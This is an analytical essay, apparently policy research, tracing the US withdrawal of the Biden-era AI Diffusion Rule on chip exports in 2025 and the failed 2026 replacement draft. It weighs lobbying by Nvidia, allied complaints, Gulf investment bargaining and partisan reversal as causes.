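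| 30 April | Two House Republicans ask for withdrawal or fundamental changes | Document |
| 7 May | News breaks that the rule will go | Anonymous source, then a BIS spokesperson |
| 8 May | Senator Ted Cruz says Trump has confirmed the plan | Named senator, relaying the president |
| 13 May | BIS announces the withdrawal | Document |

### A review with no stated outcome

Trump canceled Biden's broader AI guidelines of October 2023 in his first set of executive orders, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. He did not cancel the chip rule then. His trade policy memorandum of 20 January ordered a review of export controls, and the rule's compliance date remained 15 May.

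Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked Lutnick what he expected to happen to the rule and how he would use the public comments on it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). He replied that he was "not in a position to predict the outcome" and pointed to the memorandum, which required the Commerce Department to assess the issue and report to the president. He did not address the comments. Nominees often answer this way, so his replies are weak evidence of his opinion.

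At that stage, a tougher rule was plausible. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler on 26 February, the day before his confirmation hearing, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She welcomed the wider review because its stated aim was to close loopholes, and noted that Lutnick had said he wanted clearer controls. She expected the administration to revisit the AI Diffusion Rule and urged Kessler to strengthen it. In particular, she wanted to keep the worldwide license requirement and ensure that the most advanced AI training stayed in the United States.

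Kessler was more open than Lutnick, and seems to have objected to the rule's methods more than to its aims. In written answers that the Senate Banking Committee published, he agreed that export controls should keep advanced AI technology from adversaries "wherever located". But he had "concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule" and planned to look for "more effective, less burdensome ways to address the problem". When Warren asked him to keep the requirement that American companies hold half of their computing power in the United States, he replied only that he favored policies to "incentivize" building there.

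In another answer relevant to the argument over Chinese chips, Kessler said the United States could be justified in imposing controls alone when, for example, buyers could not get the goods from a foreign source. He later testified that Huawei's output was small, and by that account AI chips came close to meeting the condition.

The Senate confirmed Kessler on 13 March by 54 votes to 45. According to Mondaq, BIS had apparently paused work on license applications in February and had issued no official guidance since. Two months after Kessler's confirmation, the rule was due to start requiring BIS to license chip sales to most of the world.

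After a hearing on 10 April, Landon Heid, a second nominee for a senior post at BIS, gave answers that were more in line with the rule's purpose. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), he wrote that China was seeking American AI technology through smuggling and "third-country carve outs", and that export controls "must address this trend". He did not endorse the tiers, and he too avoided promising to keep the 50% requirement.

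### The letters from Congress

Around 11 April, seven Republican senators wrote to Lutnick asking him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska led the letter, and Roger Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville also signed it. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025) reproduces the text.

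The senators called the purchase limits arbitrary and expected the rule to be hard for companies to comply with and even harder for the government to enforce. They found Israel's placement in Tier 2 inexplicable. They also warned that buyers in Tier 2 countries would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes", or that technology companies there would develop their own systems outside American control.

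Parts of the letter are careless. It claims that only the 18 Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, but then describes limits on what Tier 2 countries could buy. It warns of "stalled investments" without naming one, and the Chinese substitutes it warns about were scarce.

On 30 April Lutnick received a second letter, from two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They accepted the goal of keeping AI chips from China but asked him either to withdraw the rule or to make "fundamental changes to its structure", which gave him more options than the senators had. They also offered to help write a more targeted rule.

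McCormick and Franklin compared the danger to America's loss of leadership in 5G networks. They also argued, as the senators had not, that losing foreign markets would slow American research because chip companies pay for their next generation of products out of current sales. The reasoning is sound, but Tier 2 companies accounted for so little of Nvidia's direct sales that the caps could have done much damage only by holding back a lot of future growth. They also complained in the letter that the rule limited sales "regardless of cluster size", although small orders needed no license.

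The letters showed Lutnick that some members of his own party would support a withdrawal, though nine Republicans are a small part of Congress and neither letter bound him. Both letters asked for a new rule, so neither supports withdrawing the old one without replacing it.

### The options reported in April

The most detailed account of the debate came from Reuters on 29 April. Freifeld's *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* cited three unnamed people familiar with the administration's plans and reported that officials were considering replacing the tiers with a worldwide licensing system with government-to-government agreements. The sources warned that the plans could change. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond.

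One of the anonymous sources linked the idea to Trump's trade strategy. Under the tiers, every capped country had the same published terms. If each government had to negotiate for chips separately, Washington could ask for something in return, such as lower tariffs or investment. This account fits Lutnick's statement at a conference in March that he wanted export controls to be part of trade talks.

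Another change under discussion would have made the rule stricter. A single source told Reuters that officials might cut the largest order allowed without a license from about 1,700 H100s to 500, or from about $42 million to $12.5 million at $25,000 per chip. The lower limit would have equaled about 130 of the newer GB300 chips. Israel's planned national supercomputer, with about 1,000 H100s, would have needed a license that Biden's rule did not require.

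Anthropic asked for a lower limit in its comment to BIS, dated the same day as the Reuters report, while the chip industry wanted a higher one. If the source was right, officials were taking ideas from both sides at the end of April.

Worldwide licensing could also have ended the Tier 1 countries' privileged access to chips. Under Biden's rule, a German company could buy almost any number of chips, but under the reported plan it might have needed a license until Germany and the United States signed an agreement. Poland would have got the equal treatment it wanted, though possibly because Germany had lost its advantage.

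For months, officials had said they wanted a "stronger but simpler" rule. Freifeld noted that some experts expected the opposite if the tiers disappeared. Their view was reasonable, since BIS can apply three sets of terms more easily than a different agreement with each of about 120 countries.

Two weeks before the announcement, two people spoke to Reuters under their own names, but neither worked for the administration. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, said that "some voices" wanted to eliminate the tiers and that the plan was "still a work in progress". Oracle's Ken Glueck, one of the rule's loudest critics, expected significant changes but said he did not know what they were.

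Jensen Huang of Nvidia was in Washington the next day. An Associated Press (2025) photograph shows him speaking at a White House event on investment while Trump listens. He told reporters that China was "right behind us" in AI and that the world had "changed significantly" since Biden's officials wrote the rule, according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion Rule*. Earlier that month, Trump's officials had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, so they were not simply loosening every control that the company disliked.

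### From the first reports to the announcement

On 7 May Bloomberg reported that the administration would rescind the rule. A source then told Axios that the rescission would come the next day and that new guidance would follow within a few months, as either a regulation or an executive order. Axios added that Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Trump was due to visit the following week, had been lobbying hard for looser restrictions before the deadline.

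A BIS spokesperson confirmed the substance of the plan to withdraw the rule on the record, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising "a much simpler rule" in its place. Senator Pete Ricketts welcomed the plan the same day and again asked for a new rule, according to his office's *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

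BIS published nothing on 8 May. At a Senate hearing that day, Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said Trump had confirmed plans to rescind the rule, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. Cruz's secondhand account is the clearest public sign before 13 May that the president himself had approved the decision.

The department may already have been drafting its press release. A PDF version is dated 12 May, but its file name, which GAO gives in a footnote, begins with "05.07". If those numbers are a date, someone started the document on 7 May, the day the news came out. It is not known why BIS then waited six days.

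Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May, the day of the announcement, according to the official record of his speech, *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (Trump, 2025). *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025) lists Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman, AMD's Lisa Su and Elon Musk among the executives who joined him. Nvidia's first chip sale to the Saudi company Humain became public the same day.

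David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told the forum in Riyadh that the administration had "just announced that we will be rescinding" the rule. According to the Reuters report by Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, that announcement was days old. Because Riyadh is seven hours ahead of Washington, the audience may have heard Sacks explain the decision before BIS published its release.

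Sacks complained that the rule had "literally restricted" the spread of American technology. He said Saudi Arabia posed no risk of diversion "at all" and that there was "a great deal of misunderstanding" about the subject. Yet BIS advised companies that same day on how to avoid selling to smugglers, and Singapore had charged three men in its server fraud case less than three months earlier.

Sacks also claimed that the rule was originally meant to keep chips from countries of concern, never to restrict friends and allies. This leaves out the rule's other aim, controlling where the largest computing clusters were built, which did require limits on friendly countries. He repeated his complaint in July, asking at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" Combs (2025), in *Do we have to alienate everybody?*, reports that he accused the Biden administration of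 hurting the Gulf's ambitions. Both speeches came after the decision, so they show how Sacks defended it but not what he had advised beforehand.

BIS had two reasons to act that week. Companies had to comply from 15 May, and Trump was visiting three Tier 2 countries that wanted more chips. The timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

### The press release beside the protests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gives three reasons for the withdrawal: the rule would have held back innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with other countries. Critics had already made all three complaints, sometimes in similar words.

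| Press release | Similar earlier wording | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| "stifled American innovation" | "severely curtail U.S. semiconductor innovation" | House letter, April |
| "burdensome new regulatory requirements" | "burdensome constraints on U.S. companies" | Senators' letter, April |
| "downgrading them to second-tier status" | "second basket" of less trusted countries | President Duda of Poland, January |
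| "ill-conceived and counterproductive" | "may be counterproductive" | Google, March |
| "trusted foreign countries" | "American friends and allies" | Microsoft, February |

The first two matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because almost anyone who opposes a regulation calls it burdensome and bad for innovation. TechNet had warned in March that broad chip controls would "undermine U.S. innovation", but Kessler had also written in his answers to the Senate that controls should not "unduly burden American innovators". He wrote that at least four weeks before the senators' letter, so he did not need to get the phrase from them.

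*Nvidia's flattery of Trump wins reversal of AI chip limits* places the release alongside Nvidia's January statement. The release's "ill-conceived" resembles Nvidia's "misguided", but it is also a standard insult for a predecessor's policy.

BIS also said the rule would have undermined diplomatic relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status". It could have justified the withdrawal on economic grounds alone, but this complaint repeated what Polish and Swiss officials had been telling Washington since January. The senators, Microsoft and the chip industry had made the same point on behalf of allies, so BIS may have taken it from any of them.

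BIS's word "downgrading" fits Poland, Israel and Singapore better than Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had already needed licenses. "Dozens" is vague but not exaggerated, since Tier 2 had well over a hundred members. BIS did not name any of the countries or give an example of a relationship that had suffered.

The most common industry argument, made in both congressional letters and by Microsoft and the trade associations, was that capped countries would buy Chinese chips. BIS did not give this as a reason for the withdrawal and mentioned Chinese chips only to warn companies against using them. It also did not mention the lack of public comment before the rule became binding, perhaps because it was also about to stop enforcing the rule without asking for comments.

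In his statement, Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy to American AI technology with trusted foreign countries". A verb such as "sharing" seems to be missing, which suggests that nobody checked the text carefully. The word "trusted" could still allow countries to be sorted again, since someone has to decide which ones qualify.

### Two versions of the announcement

GAO found that the PDF dated 12 May describes the department as having "initiated" a rescission, while the web page dated 13 May uses "announced". "Initiated" describes the legal position better, because the repeal had only begun. "Announced" suggests that it was complete, and Engadget reported that the rule was gone.

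The department also softened the release's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, so it now refers only to the "risks" of using them. Akin dates an updated release to 16 May. The Japan Times reported the following week that China had accused Washington of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva by issuing the original warning.

None of these changes affected the main instruction, which was that BIS officials should not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

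### What BIS promised

BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and to issue a replacement rule "in the future". With the release, it issued guidance that warned companies about using Chinese AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The guidance also listed signs of possible diversion.

Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS did not say when it would issue the replacement or what it would contain. The spokesperson had spoken of a "much simpler rule" the week before, but BIS now referred only to a "replacement rule" and mentioned none of the options that Reuters had described. Governments and companies were free of the caps but could not tell what would follow. In July 2026, more than a year later, Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS had still not issued a replacement.

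Warren's letter also describes a side effect that BIS seems to have overlooked. The agency's second chip rule of January 2025 presumed that advanced chips were controlled AI processors, in order to stop Chinese companies from ordering through front companies, as Huawei had done at TSMC. But that presumption matters only if a controlled processor needs a license for its destination, which the AI Diffusion Rule had required almost everywhere. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, she argued, a factory could again ship such chips to an unknown company in Singapore or Malaysia without a license.

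The gap was narrower than Warren, who had opposed the withdrawal, suggested in her letter. BIS maintained that companies with Chinese parent companies still needed a license wherever they were, and Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would break the law. But front companies that hid their owners were hard to recognize, which was the reason for the factory rule.

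## How much the protests explain the withdrawal

Four things could have led the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule: lobbying by companies, complaints from allied governments, a wish to trade chips for investment and other concessions, and the habit new presidents have of undoing their predecessors' rules. Each could have led to the same announcement in May 2025. Officials' actions before and after the announcement are better evidence of the reason, because each explanation would predict different behavior.

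| If this was the main cause | Officials should have |
|---|---|
| Undoing Biden's work | Canceled the rule at once and distrusted his other chip controls |
| Company lobbying | Sided with Nvidia on other exports and put no new limits in the tiers' place |
| Trading chips for concessions | Kept control over foreign purchases and asked a price for access |
| Allied complaints | Explained or corrected the rankings and spared allies in later rules |

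### A rule inherited from Biden

Republicans described the withdrawal as correcting a predecessor's mistake. Kessler said in BIS's press release that the administration rejected Biden's AI policies. In a July 2025 letter, Representative Alford (2025) praised Lutnick for the decision and credited Trump's cabinet with "unwinding Biden's bad policies".

The administration's first months don't fit this explanation well. Trump canceled Biden's AI guidelines almost immediately but left the chip rule alone. On 24 February, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that the White House was discussing how to "streamline and strengthen" the tier system. Some officials already wanted to lower the limit on orders that didn't need a license, an idea still under discussion in late April. Biden's staff had also handed over several unfinished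 plans against Chinese chipmakers, and a former Biden official said Trump's National Security Council was receptive.

These officials were willing to build on Biden's chip policy when they agreed with it. The rule was easier to drop because it was Biden's, but that doesn't explain why they spent sixteen weeks considering ways to fix it.

Trump's opposition to Biden's approach may have mattered more when his administration tried to write a replacement. In March 2026 a senior White House official said that Trump opposed any approach resembling Biden's restrictions, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). That ruled out many ways of controlling chips worldwide.

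### Nvidia's mixed record on sales to China

The decision to block Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 is strong evidence that Nvidia was not directing policy. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to stay within Biden's limits. Hawkins and colleagues report that some of Biden's security officials wanted to block it anyway, but Raimondo declined. Trump's officials blocked it less than a month before they dropped the tiers. Lai and Hawkins, in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*, put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion in writedowns, though the company eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion.

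China was also the more valuable market. In fiscal 2025, customers based there bought more than five times as much directly from Nvidia as companies based in Tier 2 countries did. An administration that only wanted to please Nvidia would have eased the controls on China first.

The Trump administration reversed the H20 decision that summer. "I think some CEOs talked the president into it," Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). He was guessing, but he had no partisan reason to embarrass Trump. Geoffrey Gertz of the think tank CNAS told Semafor that "the tech side has the upper hand", at least for the moment.

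In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as Pillsbury recounts. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the total computing power exported to China had to stay below half of what the seller shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before export.

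By March 2026 officials were considering a further limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so one Chinese company could have bought one and a half times the computing power that the abandoned cap would have allowed Poland over three years.

Nvidia therefore had influence, but it often got what it wanted late and with conditions. Personal access to Trump was not enough, as officials were still talking about strengthening the tiers three weeks after Huang met him on 31 January 2025.

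The best evidence that lobbying mattered is that the May decision on the tiers was close to what the rule's harshest corporate critics wanted. Lai and Hawkins report that Nvidia had pushed for "wholesale repeal", while officials had spent months discussing amendments. Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for amendments too, and Anthropic had asked Washington to keep the rule in force while revising it. Officials could still have reached the May decision without being persuaded by Nvidia.

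### Chips in exchange for investment

Lai and Hawkins expected the replacement to focus on direct negotiations with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and wrote that investment promises could influence the terms. They thought the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge had already "bent the conversation in the country's favor".

In a letter of 19 May 2025, Senate Democrats (2025) accused Trump of approving sales of sensitive technology to the Gulf in exchange for "illusory promises of foreign investment". They called the deals, together with the rule's withdrawal a few days earlier, a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025).

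A desire to bargain explains the Gulf deals better than it explains the withdrawal. Washington could have raised the UAE's limits, or moved it to a better tier, without changing anything for Poland or India. Instead it dropped the tiers for everyone and lost its leverage over most of the countries it might have bargained with. Polish, Indian and Swiss buyers could again import chips without a license, though their governments had conceded nothing in return. Biden's rule already offered more chips in exchange for agreements between governments, so an administration interested mainly in leverage had a reason to keep the rule and ask for more concessions.

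Officials may have given up this leverage because they expected to have stronger leverage within months. Lai and Hawkins called the withdrawal a "temporary reprieve" for countries newly under controls, and their sources expected the replacement to strengthen controls on chips abroad. No worldwide replacement followed, so most of these countries kept the reprieve, though BIS imposed new license requirements on five of them in November 2026.

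The bargaining explanation also fits the H20 reversal poorly. Senator Shaheen (2025), a Democrat, complained to Lutnick that Washington had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return", and that China had tightened its own export controls on electric-vehicle battery technology the same day. She could not know what American negotiators had asked for in private, and Semafor reported that the administration was looking for leverage in trade talks with China. But Washington announced no concession of the kind it had obtained from the UAE, though by December it was charging a fee.

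### Senators who wanted part of the rule kept

In late July 2025 the administration was debating whether to replace the tiers at all, two industry sources told Semafor. It had made no final decision, and the White House and the Commerce Department were both divided on the broader strategy. Six days before that report, Lutnick had said his department was still working on a replacement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule*.

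Semafor suggested that not issuing a new rule would give Trump more flexibility in his trade talks with China. It would also have given companies that opposed worldwide limits everything they wanted.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for a replacement rule. Alford, who thought Biden's rule would have helped China win the AI race, wanted a new one quickly so that companies would have a "stable environment". Two days after Semafor's report, Warren and Rounds sent a letter asking for a rule that would keep most frontier training in the United States and secure data centers abroad.

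Warren and Rounds reasoned that China had shown it could quickly copy advances in algorithms, so America's more durable advantage was its large stock of computing infrastructure. Foreign subsidies were drawing that infrastructure abroad. If the most advanced clusters followed, countries that did not share American interests could come to lead the development of military AI. The senators also wanted to keep the construction jobs and the work for steel and energy companies in the United States. They cited solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Americans had invented or first commercialized but China now makes on a much larger scale.

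Rounds was defending the part of the rule that had least to do with smuggling. He told Semafor that selling China second-rank chips might be wiser than forcing it to develop its own faster. He evidently cared more about where companies built the largest clusters than about keeping every Nvidia chip out of China.

Neither Alford nor the two senators got what they asked for that year, which makes the congressional letters of April 2025 look less important as causes of the withdrawal. Lutnick was asked in those letters to withdraw the old rule and write a new one, and he did only the first, which Nvidia and Oracle also wanted. Republicans in Congress probably reassured the administration that a withdrawal would be popular in their party, but they don't seem to have had much power to make it do something it was reluctant to do.

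### The draft worldwide rule of 2026

The administration came closest to issuing a replacement on 26 February 2026, when BIS sent a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. BIS had promised "a more streamlined framework" in published plans quoted by Chemical Facility Security News. According to Axios, the 129-page draft was the agency's sixth version.

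A draft rule would have required American approval for nearly every export of AI chips, wherever the buyer was, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). It dropped the exemption for Tier 1 countries and made the conditions depend mainly on the size of the purchase.

Alper and Nellis (2026) described the conditions in *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, based on a document they had seen. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says the thresholds were measured in Nvidia GB300s, so they can be compared with the abandoned country cap.

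| Chips | Reported condition | In old country caps |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to prevent clustering | Less than 0.1 |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances between governments | Up to 7.6 |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Up to 15 |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees | More than 15 |

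Alper and Nellis write that Washington might require investment or security guarantees for the largest purchases, but according to the Fudan analysis, which relies on other press reports, it would have required both.

A thousand GB300s have about as much computing power as 3,800 H100s, so the exemption for small orders would have covered more than twice as much computing power as Biden's. But it would have been less useful, because buyers would have had to accept software that prevented the chips from being linked with others in a larger cluster, so they couldn't have combined several small orders to train a big model.

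The draft was in one way more generous to large projects than the tiers, because the reported terms included no national cap. A Malaysian or Emirati developer could have asked for hundreds of thousands of chips if its government was willing to negotiate. But Poland and Germany would have been worse off than they were in March 2026, when neither needed a license for ordinary purchases. If Poland had spent its entire 1 billion zloty AI program on some 10,000 H100s, its government would have had to give Washington assurances that Biden's rule did not require for purchases within the country cap.

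The Fudan analysis gives a larger example, the British company Nscale, which planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Although Britain had been in Tier 1, Nscale's European sites could have needed American inspection. The analysis also predicts that Washington would have demanded confidential business information, but this prediction is based on how BIS treats approved buyers under other rules.

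The Commerce Department was open about the connection with its Gulf deals. It said on X that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It also promised not to return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

Objections came quickly, some from inside the government. A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or his wish to encourage exports of American AI. Another administration official called it "a very, very early set of ideas". That is hard to believe, because the draft was the sixth version and could not have left the Commerce Department without Lutnick's signature. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

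Saif Khan, a former Biden security official who worked at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected for a different reason. Because the license requirement applied everywhere, he worried that officials wanted it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security", though he thought the rule could reduce smuggling and make the largest AI data centers more secure.

BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the press first described it. The official notice gave no reason, according to Freifeld's *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). People who knew the draft told her that it, too, seemed quite burdensome. "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," a US official said, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A former official thought the withdrawal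 probably reflected disagreement within the administration, which fits what Axios had heard from the White House.

Three days later another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups and propose complete packages of AI technology for export. This program was much closer than the draft to what the White House official had said Trump wanted, but it was not a hurried substitute, since Trump had ordered it in July 2025.

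The episode supports the bargaining explanation, since Lutnick's department tried to make trading chips for investment a general rule. It also supports the lobbying explanation, because the White House again rejected worldwide limits that the industry opposed. The two explanations may describe different people in the administration. Axios reported that Trump himself saw chip exports as a bargaining tool, but he could bargain with each government as he liked without a rule that announced the terms in advance.

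### Allied complaints and American conduct

Allies' complaints were probably not the main reason for the withdrawal. In May 2025 the Commerce Department criticized Biden for reducing dozens of countries to "second-tier status", but ten months later its own draft proposed a license requirement for all of them and for the 18 countries Biden had exempted.

The draft never became law, so officials who cared about allies may have helped stop it. But the White House official quoted by Axios objected on the subject of promoting American exports, and the Reuters and Axios reports quote no allied government. Allies had only about a week to protest publicly between the first reports and the withdrawal.

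The tariff of January 2026 is further evidence that allies' interests did not come first. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, largely to collect his fee on sales to China. Mayer Brown warned that companies importing those chips before selling them abroad would have to pay it even if the customer was not Chinese. A Dutch or Polish buyer could have faced a higher price because of an arrangement with Beijing.

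The administration also did not respond to what individual governments had asked for. Poland wanted a reason for its ranking and a place in Tier 1, and got neither. The UAE protested far less in public but offered a lot of money, and it received a deal in May 2025 and a better export status in July 2026. Money was not the only difference, because the UAE's help in the war against Iran also counted in its favor in 2026.

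Allied complaints probably had more effect through companies than on their own. Microsoft and the chip industry's lobbyists used Poland's exclusion as an argument against the caps, and Republican senators used Israel's. A company has a better chance of being heard when it complains on behalf of a NATO ally than when it complains about its own lost sales, which sounds self-interested. If Nvidia and the cloud companies had been content with the rule, Poland's objections would probably have led only to more diplomatic talks.

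### What the protests probably changed

The companies' protests are probably why officials withdrew the rule instead of revising it. In late April 2025 they were still discussing changes, but by 7 May they had decided to drop the rule without having a replacement ready. Nvidia wanted this, and most of the administration's earlier plans did not involve it. The White House's rejection of "diffusion 2.0" in March 2026 makes it more likely that the companies had a lasting influence. The main reason for caution is the H20 restriction, which shows that the same officials could ignore Nvidia in April 2025.

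The protests are a weaker explanation for the timing of the withdrawal. Companies had objected since before the rule came out, but officials acted when the compliance date and Trump's Gulf trip fell in the same week. The administration was divided and might have gone on discussing amendments through the summer if it had not faced that deadline. It might also have postponed compliance instead of dropping the rule if Trump had not been about to visit the Gulf.

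Allied governments' main contribution was their complaint about second-tier status, which BIS repeated. BIS's later conduct gives little reason to think the complaint was decisive, though it may have strengthened the position of officials who already wanted to withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS announced the change "amid protests" from industry and allies, which is accurate about the timing but does not establish the cause.

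The week between 29 April and 7 May is the largest gap in the public record. Huang was at the White House that week, and Emirati and Saudi officials were lobbying before Trump's visit, but nobody has published an account of who persuaded the president or what they told him. It is also unknown whether the Emiratis made their investments conditional on ending the caps. The report on export controls that Trump ordered in January 2025, the successive drafts of the replacement and the notes of his meetings with Huang might settle these questions. If they showed that Trump had promised the Gulf states an end to the caps before Huang arrived, the companies' part in the decision would look much smaller.
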